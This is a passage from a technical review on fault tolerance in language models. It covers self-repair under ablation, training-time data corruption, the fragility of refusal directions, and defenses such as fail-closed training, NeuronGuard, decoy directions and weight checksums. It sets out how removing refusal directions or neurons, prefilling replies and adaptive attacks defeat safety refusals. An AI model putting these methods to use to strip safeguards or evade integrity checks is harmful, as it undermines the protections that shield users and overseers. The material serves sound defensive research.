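Other results suggest that self-repair weakens as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Their measure is the lead of the right name's score over the wrong one's. They split the effect of ablating the heads that retrieve the name into separate terms:

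$$\text{loss at the output} = \text{direct loss} - \text{released suppression} - \text{backup} - \text{normalization}.$$

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and neurons. The rest was due to normalization. They then inflicted similar direct losses on six models of the Pythia family, and repeated the test while preventing the main suppressing and backup heads from responding:

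| Weights | Direct loss | Loss at the output | Loss with these responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models slightly overcompensated for the loss (the negative values), while more than half of it reached the output in the three larger ones. Smaller models have more suppression to release, about 25% of the normal lead in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. The large models still have protective responses, since the loss is bigger without them (last column), but these leave much of the damage unrepaired.

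Rounding the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits had a similar effect, with 55% of the direct loss reaching the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. These results cover one very simple task and models of at most 12 billion weights. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and need suppression to correct this, whereas larger ones form the answer more precisely. If so, self-repair in small models is a by-product of imprecision, and better training could remove it. Training on a narrow task may instead strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on this kind of sentence steadily increased the self-repair of one important head, until its behavior changed abruptly.

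### Is self-repair redundancy?

Restoration in von Neumann's circuits shrinks errors and leaves the signal intact, but released suppression shrinks both by the same factor, so the error stays just as large relative to the signal. If a head writes $x$ and later components subtract $0.7x$, then $0.3x$ reaches the output, and a fault that changes $x$ by 10% also changes the output signal by 10%. An ablated head looks unimportant in such a model mainly because the model was already canceling most of what the head wrote.

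Rescaling by the normalization layer is no closer to redundancy. It amplifies whatever remains in the stream, right or wrong.

Heads that can take over a task come closer to a spare machine that starts when the first one stops, and there is some evidence that such heads exist. Rushing and Nanda describe an experiment on sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the later "backup" heads received the residual stream as it was before the main heads acted. The backup heads then began to copy the name themselves. But both sets of heads depend on the same signal that a name needs copying, so a fault in that signal could disable them all, much as a defect in a chip can disable every copy running on it.

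Even if spares of this kind were common, these measurements would not guarantee a network's behavior. Self-repair studies report averages, but the effect varies widely between tokens. They also usually damage one layer or one group of heads while everything else works. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation puts a network into states that no input would produce, so some apparent self-repair may be an artifact of the experiment. Replacing a layer's output with its normal output from another prompt is also a mild fault compared with a flipped exponent bit, which can produce values thousands of times too large.

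### Where a model depends on very few parts

Much of a function can sometimes depend on a single component, which would not happen if gradient descent had spread each function over many components. Ahmad and colleagues found that one of the more than 450,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct accounted for over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. When they replaced its activation with the one from the opposite statement, the right answer's lead shrank by 53%. Replacing the activations of two neurons in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models had about the same effect. The right answer still led on average, so the other components can typically outweigh this fault, but the answer could become wrong for statements where the lead was smaller to begin with.

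A more extreme case is the super weight, a single weight whose loss badly damages the model's general ability. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) identified such weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B by looking for unusually large spikes in the activations, and confirmed that they are critical by setting them to zero. The effect did not appear in Gemma-2-9B-it, where setting the largest weights to zero did no harm, so a weight's size is not enough to identify it as critical.

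Random fault injection will almost never reveal a weight like this. In a model with 7 billion weights, each run has a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting a particular weight, so a campaign of a million runs has about a 0.01% chance of finding it. The average measured in such a campaign may still predict the effect of random hardware errors quite well, since they are just as unlikely to hit that weight, but it doesn't predict the damage an adversary could do by targeting the weight deliberately.

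### Faults during training

Silent data corruption occurs regularly in large training runs. It disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six incidents in one 54-day run, according to figures quoted in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

Training tolerates many of these errors. *LLM-PRISM* simulated a permanent defect in one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on model size and number format, ended with a normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Defects that caused an error in at most 1% of training steps did no measurable harm. When the defect caused an error at every step, the median perplexity in float16 was 28.6, compared with 28.5 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs had perplexities above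 192.

Failures were easier to notice in lower-precision formats. With the smaller model, 42% of runs crashed in an 8-bit floating-point format, compared with 17% in float16. Only 0.5% of the 8-bit runs finished without crashing but with a changed perplexity, compared with 11% of the float16 runs. A crash is often better than an unnoticed change, because engineers can restart a crashed run but may deploy a worse model without knowing it.

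A model can be damaged even if its perplexity is normal. Some of the larger models had close to normal perplexity but did worse than fault-free models on two tests of language understanding. *TrainSDC* also finds that a fault's immediate effect doesn't reliably predict its lasting effect. Faults in the queries and keys of the attention heads barely changed the training loss at first, yet left the largest difference at the end. Faults elsewhere in the forward calculation caused bigger jumps that faded.

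The backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, is more sensitive because its errors go directly into the weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found that each fault injected into the backward pass set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Detecting suspicious updates and repeating the step brought the final loss back to normal and slowed training by about 1%. All three studies measured only the trained models' loss or their performance on general language tests, so they don't show whether a model trained on faulty hardware still refuses the requests it should.

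### Training a network to expect damage

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random neurons during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation for self-repair, although researchers who first saw backup heads in GPT-2 suspected it had caused them, since it would be expected to produce redundancy. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself may occasionally break a component during training, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss. Dropout may even discourage some forms of correction. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between neighboring layers in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout could be the reason, though they did not test this by training a model with and without dropout.

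It is unclear how much fault tolerance dropout adds to a language model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured its effect only on small digit classifiers. McCourt and colleagues trained language models with faults, but compared them with models that never had faults. Measuring the benefit of training with faults would also require models of the same size that were trained without faults and then run with them.

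Both methods prepare a network for crash faults, such as the loss of a tenth of its activations. The bit flips that do most of the harm in language models instead turn an ordinary number into an enormous one, and neither method trains a network to tolerate an activation that is 65,536 times too large.

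## Redundancy in how language models refuse harmful requests

When a language model loses a component, self-repair partly restores its ability to complete factual sentences, but the studies that measured this did not test refusal. A model might repair its answers about athletes but still comply with a harmful request after losing a single component. Researchers can now test refusal by identifying the patterns inside a model that cause it, removing them, and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers.

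### What a refusal direction is

The residual stream holds several thousand numbers for each token. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers, in which some go up and others go down in set proportions. The pattern can be strong, weak or absent. A refusal direction is one that is stronger when the model processes requests it refuses than when it processes harmless ones.

That difference doesn't prove that the pattern causes refusal, so researchers test this with two experiments. In the first, they add the pattern while the model processes a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. If the model refuses, the pattern is enough to cause refusal. In the second, they remove the pattern while the model processes a harmful request it would normally refuse. If the model complies, its usual refusal depends on the pattern. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, credits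 Arditi and colleagues with demonstrating both effects in 2024.

Removing a direction is a crash fault in a component that is spread over many neurons. It is also a targeted fault, because someone has to choose the direction, and a random hardware error is very unlikely to hit exactly that one. But a prompt can have nearly the same effect. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's refusal) and found that all of them weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. In one retrained version of the model Gemma2-9B, a jailbreak that disguises the request weakened it by 96% and worked on 82% of harmful requests. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its reply cut the success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random pattern of the same size left it at 80%. So this jailbreak worked by causing an internal fault, and a model that tolerates such faults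 should also be harder to jailbreak.

### Several directions, one point of failure

Coalson and Hong gave four models 200 harmful requests each, first undamaged and then with one refusal direction removed:

| Model | Answered when undamaged | Answered with one direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% |

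This is surprising because a model can have more than one refusal direction. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, as *Minionese* explains. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The kinds ranged from refusing hate speech to refusing questions that leave out necessary information. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and some pairs were close to 0.

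Adding any one of the eleven directions had almost the same effect, although having eleven distinct directions looks like redundancy. In the Gemma model, each one raised the refusal rate to over 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in wording. With some directions the model stressed that it isn't human, and with others it said briefly that it didn't understand, or warned about the law.

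Removing a direction specific to one kind of refusal undid less than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of 33 cases. Removing a single direction common to all eleven kinds undid between 70% and 87%, depending on the model. To explain this, Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features that all kinds of refusal share, and a longer list of features for particular topics and styles. The eleven directions combine features differently, but all draw on this core, so they have a common cause of failure.

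Recognizing harm doesn't provide a backup for refusal either. *Minionese* cites experiments that separate a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. After a jailbreak suppresses refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful, but it answers anyway.

There is some evidence that language models have backup features for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for the features on which refusal depends in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Of the 110 critical features they found in the Llama model, 77 were inactive on the requests for which they mattered and switched on only after other features were suppressed. The undamaged model answered 71 of 861 harmful requests. It answered 372 when the researchers suppressed only the active features, and about 600 when they also suppressed the dormant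 ones. The dormant features therefore preserved roughly 230 refusals, but about 300 others were lost despite them.

Refusal also depends on a small part of the network. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025) found that in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, only 1% to 2% of neurons causally influenced safety behavior, and these were mostly in the early and middle layers. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) reports that altering a very small share of the weights in an older 7-billion-parameter model can remove much of its refusal while leaving its general ability nearly unchanged.

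This concentration matters little for random faults, which are no more likely to hit safety neurons than other neurons, but it means an adversary has to damage only a few thousand of the several hundred thousand neurons.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal directions

Coalson and Hong try to create the missing redundancy by training. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Find a direction that carries refusal in the current model.
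2. Block this direction, along with those from all earlier rounds, in every layer whenever the model processes a harmful training request.
3. Retrain the model until it refuses the harmful requests despite the block.

After ten rounds, the model has had to learn to refuse with ten directions blocked. They are blocked only during training, so the finished model runs normally and as fast as before.

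In round $k$, with the directions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ blocked, the training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \Pr(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request};\ r_1,\dots,r_k \text{ blocked}) \;+\; \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{original model}\,\|\,\text{new model}).$$

The first term is small when the damaged model gives the refusal from the training data. The second term measures how far the new model's predictions on harmless requests have moved from those of the original. Without the second term, a model could learn to refuse everything, and with $\lambda=0$, Gemma2-2B answered only 41% of harmless requests. Coalson and Hong used $\lambda=1$.

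This method differs from previous ones mainly in that it blocks the earlier directions as well as the new one. Suppose the first round blocks direction A and the model learns to refuse through B. If the second round blocks only B, the model can return to A without learning to refuse when both are missing. Blocking A and B together forces it to learn another way to refuse.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that only look harmful, such as a question about killing weeds. The original model wrote almost all the replies. In a test on Gemma2-2B, using ready-made replies instead almost doubled the number of successful attacks, perhaps because the model learned to imitate a style other than its own. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, while two of the rival methods take about eleven times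 as much.

### Results against jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong trained five models with 2 to 14 billion weights and tested each with six jailbreak methods, mostly on 200 harmful requests. Three methods searched for new prompts that would jailbreak each trained model. The other three used fixed templates or rewrote the request without adapting to the model. A judge model labeled each reply as harmful or not.

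They ran the same tests on four other training methods. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. CAT (continuous adversarial training) and LAT (latent adversarial training) train a model to resist small disturbances chosen to make it comply. CAT applies them to the numbers that represent the input, and LAT applies them to the activations inside the network. DeepRefusal blocks one refusal direction at random places in the network during training.

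These are the averages over the five models:

| Training | Successful attacks | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but harmful-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 96.8% | 58.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 94.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 97.5% | 79.6% |

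Fail-closed training has the lowest attack success rate, but it beats LAT by only 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference just includes zero ($p=0.051$), so the difference is not statistically significant. The interval accounts only for variation in the choice of prompts, and retraining the models could shift the results in either direction.

The difference on harmless requests is larger. Coalson and Hong report an average compliance of 88.5% for fail-closed training (the mean of the last two columns), compared with 77.6% for LAT. The advantage comes mostly from harmless requests that look harmful. There were only 50 of these per model, and they came from the same benchmark as the 200 in the training data. Although the test requests were new to the model, it had trained on others in the same style, which may have given fail-closed training an advantage over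 methods that had not used this benchmark for training.

Several results are much weaker than the average:

- On Gemma2-9B, one of the six jailbreaks still worked on 21.5% of requests. It never worked on the LAT and DeepRefusal versions of that model.
- If an attacker can write the first words of the model's reply, Llama3-8B complies with between 83.5% and 87.5% of harmful requests. This is the model that did best against the six jailbreaks, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time. For three of the other models, the rate stayed at or below 5.5%.
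- An attacker who could try 7,200 random variations of each request eventually succeeded on 14% of requests with Llama2-7B and 12% with Gemma2-2B. Without the training, the figures were 98% and 82%. DeepRefusal did better on Gemma2-2B, at 8%.
- On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal allowed 0.7% of attacks and fail-closed training 1.9%. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 65% of harmless requests, against almost 100%.

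Llama3-8B is the most worrying case for a guarantee, because it resisted six attacks almost perfectly but failed badly on a seventh.

### Removing the directions again

To test whether the model had become redundant, Coalson and Hong removed the ten training directions from Llama3-8B one after another and counted how many of 200 harmful requests it answered. The share rose from 0% to 1%. With a variant of the method that blocks only the newest direction in each round, the share climbed steadily as they removed more directions and reached 97% after they had removed all ten.

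The variant had also learned several directions that can cause refusal. Adding any one of five of them made it refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, as did adding any one of five directions in the fail-closed model. Having several directions that each cause refusal is therefore weak evidence of fault tolerance. The two models differ only when several directions fail together, so a test that removes one component at a time can miss the difference.

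In the tenth round, though, the method trains the model to refuse with exactly these ten directions blocked. The test used new requests but blocked the same directions, so it mainly shows that the training met its objective. It also doesn't show that the model has ten working backups, because only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests and the other five were close to zero. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction can capture, but they have not identified those ways.

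In Llama3-8B, removing one refusal direction that the training had not blocked did far more damage than removing ten that it had. Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new refusal direction, and when they removed only that one, the model answered 17% of harmful requests. The undefended model would have answered 93%, so the training still helped a great deal. On the other three models tested this way, the rate was at most 1.5%.

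Fail-closed training did better on the same test than LAT, the method closest to it in resisting jailbreaks. With one direction removed, the LAT version of Llama3-8B answered 51.5% of harmful requests and the LAT version of Gemma2-2B answered 56.5%. A model can evidently resist hostile prompts well and still be vulnerable to internal damage.

### Removing neurons instead

The neuron tests are stronger evidence because the training never removed individual neurons. Coalson and Hong switched off different numbers of safety-related neurons in four models and measured refusal and general ability. Three of the undefended models failed to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests after losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The fail-closed models lost about 19% before their failure rate exceeded 85%. Llama3-8B, the most robust undefended model, reached an 88% failure rate at a 13%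 loss of accuracy, while its fail-closed version reached only 78% at a loss of nearly 25%.

An adversary can therefore still remove most refusals, but doing so makes the model less useful. Ensuring that loss is a reasonable goal for a defense that can't rule out an attack altogether. The failure rates may be overestimates, because the test counted a reply as a failure if it didn't begin like a refusal, so nonsense from a badly damaged model would count as compliance.

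### An alarm with several triggers

In the best case, fail-closed training gives a model several pathways, any of which can trigger a refusal. That makes the final decision an OR gate rather than a majority vote. Suppose there are five pathways, each of which misses a harmful request 10% of the time and wrongly reacts to a harmless one 2% of the time, all independently. The model misses a harmful request only if all five do, and wrongly refuses a harmless one if any of them reacts:

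$$0.1^5 = 0.001\%, \qquad 1-0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$$

A majority vote among the five would miss 0.86% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 0.008% of harmless ones. The OR gate masks crash faults much better but is much more prone to false alarms.

Adding one of three learned directions to Llama3-8B made it refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. The share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the five models answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. Refusing a harmless request is usually safer than answering a harmful one, but a Byzantine fault in a single pathway could make such a model refuse almost everything.

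An adversary might also push a direction the opposite way, instead of removing it, to counteract the pathways that still work. Coalson and Hong tested removal on harmful requests but did not test this reversal.

The term "fail-closed" also overstates the result. The training masks partial failures, which makes a complete failure less likely, but nothing in it would make one of these models refuse by default if every refusal pathway failed.

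### Spreading refusal over more neurons

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to neurons. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly finds the 5% of neurons in each layer that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them. It also trains the damaged model to make nearly the same predictions as the intact one. As other neurons take over, it switches those off too.

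After safety neurons were removed, a Llama model with 8 billion weights failed on 89% of harmful requests without this training and 4% with it. The failure rate was 22% with SafeNeuron, an earlier method that freezes a fixed set of safety neurons so that others have to learn the same function. When Gao and colleagues kept the set of neurons fixed in their own method, the failure rate rose to 29%, so updating the set seems to matter.

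They also tested the defense against two adaptive attackers who knew how it worked. One searched for safety neurons again after each of several removals, and the other used a more flexible search than the defense does. The failure rates were 9% and 5%, respectively. These results are encouraging, but they come from the team that designed the defense and cover only one model.

It is less clear why the method works. Gao and colleagues attribute its success to spreading refusal over more neurons, which training with missing neurons should cause. But a version with that training and without the requirement for similar predictions failed on 78% of requests, compared with 71% for a version that never removed any neurons. Removing neurons during training therefore helped only in combination with the other parts of the method.

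*NeuronGuard* also includes a theorem, which sounds closer to the guarantee that this whole question is about. It assumes that a layer has $s$ safety neurons and that an attacker can exploit each of them independently with probability $\alpha$. If the defense has covered a share $\rho$ of them, the attacker's chance of exploiting at least one falls from

$$1-(1-\alpha)^s \quad\text{to}\quad 1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}.$$

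With 100 neurons, $\alpha=2\%$ and $\rho=80\%$, the chance falls from 87% to 33%. The theorem shows that an upper bound on attack success also falls if the intact and damaged models make similar enough predictions.

The covered neurons are switched off only during training, so an attacker can tamper with them in the finished model like any others. The proof assumes the attacker can't reach them. The formula also treats every safety neuron as another point where an attack can succeed, which implies that spreading refusal over more neurons would make the model less safe. Redundancy should make it safer, since an attacker would have to defeat all the neurons, with probability $\alpha^s$. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the finished model is redundant. Even if the assumptions held, a lower upper bound on the failure rate wouldn't show that the actual rate is lower.

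### Misleading the attacker

A defense can also leave the refusal mechanism unchanged but make it harder to find. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a strong but irrelevant signal that appears when the model reads harmful requests. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction is likely to find the decoy and remove that instead. The method takes about two minutes on one GPU and doesn't retrain the model. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it cut the success rate of a standard removal attack from 85% to 1.8%.

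When the attacker adapted to the defense, the success rate rose to 65%. The best trained defense in the comparison didn't do much better, at 58%. The comparison covered LAT and ReFAT (which trains a model to keep refusing when one direction is missing), but not fail-closed training. It still shows that a low failure rate against a standard attack may mean little.

The decoy adds no redundancy, since refusal still depends on the same parts as before. Its success against the standard attack also makes other experiments harder to interpret. If removing a direction leaves refusal intact, researchers can't tell from the failure rate whether the model has a backup or they removed the wrong direction.

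### Safety from the start of training

Most developers teach refusal after a model has already learned to predict text. Safety pretraining instead changes the text from which the model first learns. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights, which different combinations of four measures had produced:

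- filtering out unsafe text
- rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones
- tagging text as harmful or safe
- adding dialogues that contain refusals

Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after removing a refusal direction. The version with all four measures lost the fewest refusals. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused most harmful requests at first but answered many of them after the removal. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues reduced this loss. They conclude that combining measures spreads safety over more of the network, while a single measure concentrates it in a part that is easy to remove.

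That explanation is plausible, but the study measured only the replies, not how refusal is distributed inside the models. It also calls training on refusals alone fragile, although none of the six versions tests that training by itself. The evidence comes from a very small model, 100 requests and one simple edit. With 50 harmful requests, a difference of two or three refusals between versions could easily be due to chance.

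The study also included larger models without this kind of pretraining. Llama-3.3 lost the most refusals, while Qwen3 lost none. Qwen3 might have redundancy, or the edit might have missed the direction that controls its refusals. A different Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, lost 87% of its refusals when Joad and colleagues removed a single shared direction. Researchers should therefore test the second explanation before crediting Qwen3 with fault tolerance.

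If safety pretraining spreads refusal more widely, it could complement fail-closed training, which starts from a finished model. None of these studies combined the two.

### What an independent test would have to show

For directions, the guarantee would be that the model still refuses every harmful request in a given set after the removal of any set $S$ of at most $m$ directions and all their combinations. The experiment with ten directions tested one such $S$ on 200 requests, but the residual stream of Llama3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so even a single direction can be chosen in infinitely many ways. The guarantee must fail if $m$ is 4,096, because the whole stream could then be removed. How large $m$ can be before it fails is unknown, but the 17% result shows that for Llama3-8B it already fails at $m=1$ for some requests. A verifier for bit flips can't settle this either, because it checks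 short lists of altered weights in far smaller networks.

Testing can still give much better evidence than there is now. The search for weaknesses should start from the finished model and ignore the directions that training blocked. A separate team should run it with several search methods, including some that don't assume refusal lies along a direction. The attacker should know the defense and keep adapting to it, because the decoy method looked excellent until it faced an attacker who did.

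The test should also combine faults. The pathways may all depend on the same early step that recognizes a request as harmful, and a single fault there could disable them all. Removing directions, neurons and weights in different combinations would help find such a common cause. Pairing internal damage with jailbreak prompts would also help, because a prompt may weaken the pathways that the damage left intact.

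The testers must also measure general ability. The result would be convincing if refusal survived until the damage had made the model nearly useless for everything else, and if harmless requests still got proper answers at lower levels of damage. The testers would also need to remove random patterns of the same size for comparison, and have people check a sample of the judge's labels. They should include models trained to reason step by step, which Coalson and Hong did not test and which may refuse differently.

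Even a perfect score on a small set of requests cannot establish a very low failure rate. Llama3-8B failed on 2 of 200 requests (1%), which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.6%. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000, a model would have to refuse about 30,000 randomly chosen harmful requests without a failure, and the result would apply only to that kind of request and that pattern of damage.

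## Guarding and replicating the whole model

Retraining can make refusal harder to damage, but nobody can yet prove how much damage a retrained model can withstand. Engineers can instead leave the network unchanged and check from the outside that it still computes the same function as when it was released. This protects refusal without anyone having to define it.

### Detecting a fault or masking it

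If two copies of a computation give different results, at least one is faulty, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three copies, a majority vote can mask a fault in any one of them. Error-correcting codes also need more redundancy to correct errors than to detect them. If a memory stores each bit as 000 or 111, the two codewords differ in three positions, so the code has distance 3. One or two flips can't turn one codeword into the other, so a decoder can detect them. A decoder can instead correct a single flip, since 010 is closer to 000 than to 111, but it will then return the wrong bit when there are two flips. In general, a code with distance $d$ can detect up to $d-1$ errors or correct up to $(d-1)/2$, rounded down.

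Detection is enough where the system can safely stop. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the signals red.

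A chatbot, like a train, can usually stop safely. If two runs disagree, it can withhold the reply and try again. Stopping is not safe for a system like ACAS Xu, because an aircraft on a collision course needs advice within seconds. An agent that stops halfway through a series of payments may leave the accounts in a worse state than if it had never started. Stopping a separate filter that screens requests is also dangerous if the model behind it keeps answering. An adversary who can cause detectable faults at will can also shut the service down whenever they like.

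Running everything twice doubles the computation, so Huang and colleagues repeat only the step that produces the first token of the reply. The second attempt reuses the keys and values already stored for the prompt. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the run and starts again. This detected 82.2% of the harmful calculation faults injected while the model read the prompt or generated the first token, and it increased the wait for that token by 3.4%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the stored keys and values, which both attempts share. *TrainSDC* applies partial repetition to training by calculating all queries and keys twice and comparing short fingerprints of the results. Combined with two other safeguards, this slowed the training of two small models by 1.7% to 6.8%.

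### Protecting the stored weights

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which gives a distance of 4, enough to correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. This design would have corrected the single flip in the GPUHammer attack. GPUHammer reports that turning on error correction slows machine-learning workloads by up to 10% on the GPU it attacked. The memory would detect but not correct two flips in the same weight, as in the experiments by Rubey and colleagues. Three flips can look like a single flip in another codeword, in which case the memory changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

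This protection covers only stored data. Khosla (2026) notes in *Calibrating the Checksum* that memory codes don't address errors in arithmetic, and according to Huang and colleagues, some GPUs and some on-chip memories lack full protection. The protection also depends on the encoding and decoding circuits working correctly. The codes also can't detect tampering through software. If an intruder overwrites a weight, the memory computes check bits for the new value, so the result is a valid codeword.

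A cryptographic hash can detect that kind of change. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. An operator can store the hash of the approved weights somewhere safe and compare it with the hash of the weights in use. For practical purposes, a match rules out changes to any number of weights, including retraining, which no redundancy theorem covers.

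However, a hash can't correct anything, so the operator also needs a clean copy of the weights to reload. It doesn't detect errors in arithmetic, or flaws that the weights already had when the operator approved them. It also only shows whether the weights are unchanged at the moment of the check. A model with 27 billion 16-bit weights takes up 54 gigabytes, and one processor core can hash very roughly 2 gigabytes per second, so a full check takes about half a minute, or less if many cores share the work. A chatbot generates many tokens per second, so the operator can't repeat the check before each one, and someone could change a weight just after one check and restore it before the next.

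The operator must trust the stored hash, the program that computes the new one, and the machine it runs on. An attacker who controls that machine can report the stored hash instead of computing a new one. The check must also read the copy of the model in GPU memory, because hashing the file on disk can't detect a bit that flipped after loading.

### Checking the arithmetic

There is a cheap way to check matrix multiplications without repeating them. Suppose the first matrix below holds the activations for two tokens, one per row, and the second holds the weights:

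$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by the weights gives $4\cdot5+6\cdot7=62$ and $4\cdot6+6\cdot8=72$, which must equal the column sums of the product. If a fault turns 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, which reveals the error.

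A second set of checksums can locate the error. The rows of the weight matrix add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the product should add up to $1\cdot11+2\cdot15=41$ and $3\cdot11+4\cdot15=93$. The second row adds up to 97 instead, so the error is in the second row and first column, and subtracting 4 corrects it. For large matrices, this takes far less work than a second multiplication.

Checksums can miss a corrupted weight if they are calculated from the same corrupted copy. If the weight 5 changes to 9 before the multiplication, the first column of the product becomes 23 and 55, which add up to 78. The column check passes because it also gives $4\cdot9+6\cdot7=78$. Weight row sums that the operator computed before the corruption, 11 and 15, would reveal the error, because the rows of the product should add up to 41 and 93 but now add up to 45 and 105.

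The two sides match exactly for whole numbers. Language models mostly use rounded numbers, so the two sides differ slightly even on working hardware, and the check needs a threshold. The classical formula for this threshold does not work for bfloat16 when the sums have thousands of terms. Khosla measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random matrices and set the threshold so that about one multiplication in a million would raise a false alarm. The check then detected 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent bits, or 76%, which was below the 90% target set in advance. It detected none of 600 faults in the lowest digits, which change a number by at most about 3%.

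The check adds moderate overhead on current hardware. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, measured about 6% to 13% on models with 3 to 14 billion weights, not counting the calculation of the thresholds. They compared the check with a test that needs less computation, based on the fact that no entry of a product can exceed the length of its row times the length of its column. In the example, the longest row, (3, 4), has length 5 and the longest column, (6, 8), has length 10, so no entry can exceed 50. This test would miss the faulty 47, but it would catch a number that a flipped exponent bit had made thousands of times too large.

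This test added less than 5% overhead, and almost none on the two larger models. In ordinary models, it detected 99% as many faults as the checksums, which suggests that both mainly detect very large errors. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where small errors matter more, it detected only 55% as many. Neither method raised a false alarm. Some undetected errors entered the stored keys and values and affected later tokens.

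Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by applying checksums only to the operations where faults do the most harm. Protecting about 31% of the matrix work prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. Altenbernd and colleagues did not apply checksums to the multiplications inside attention, because fast GPU programs merge them with other steps. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) reorders the attention calculation so that special hardware can compute a checksum along the way.

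The results on real defective hardware are less encouraging. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), checksums raised frequent alarms on one faulty machine and few or none on the others. The missed errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold or may have occurred outside the protected multiplications. The check also slows the GPU, which may have made the defects appear less often. Tests that inject bit flips could therefore overstate how effective checksums are.

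Even with a perfect detection rate, the operator has to trust the component that compares the sums, because a fault that skips the comparison makes every result look correct.

### Running one model on several machines

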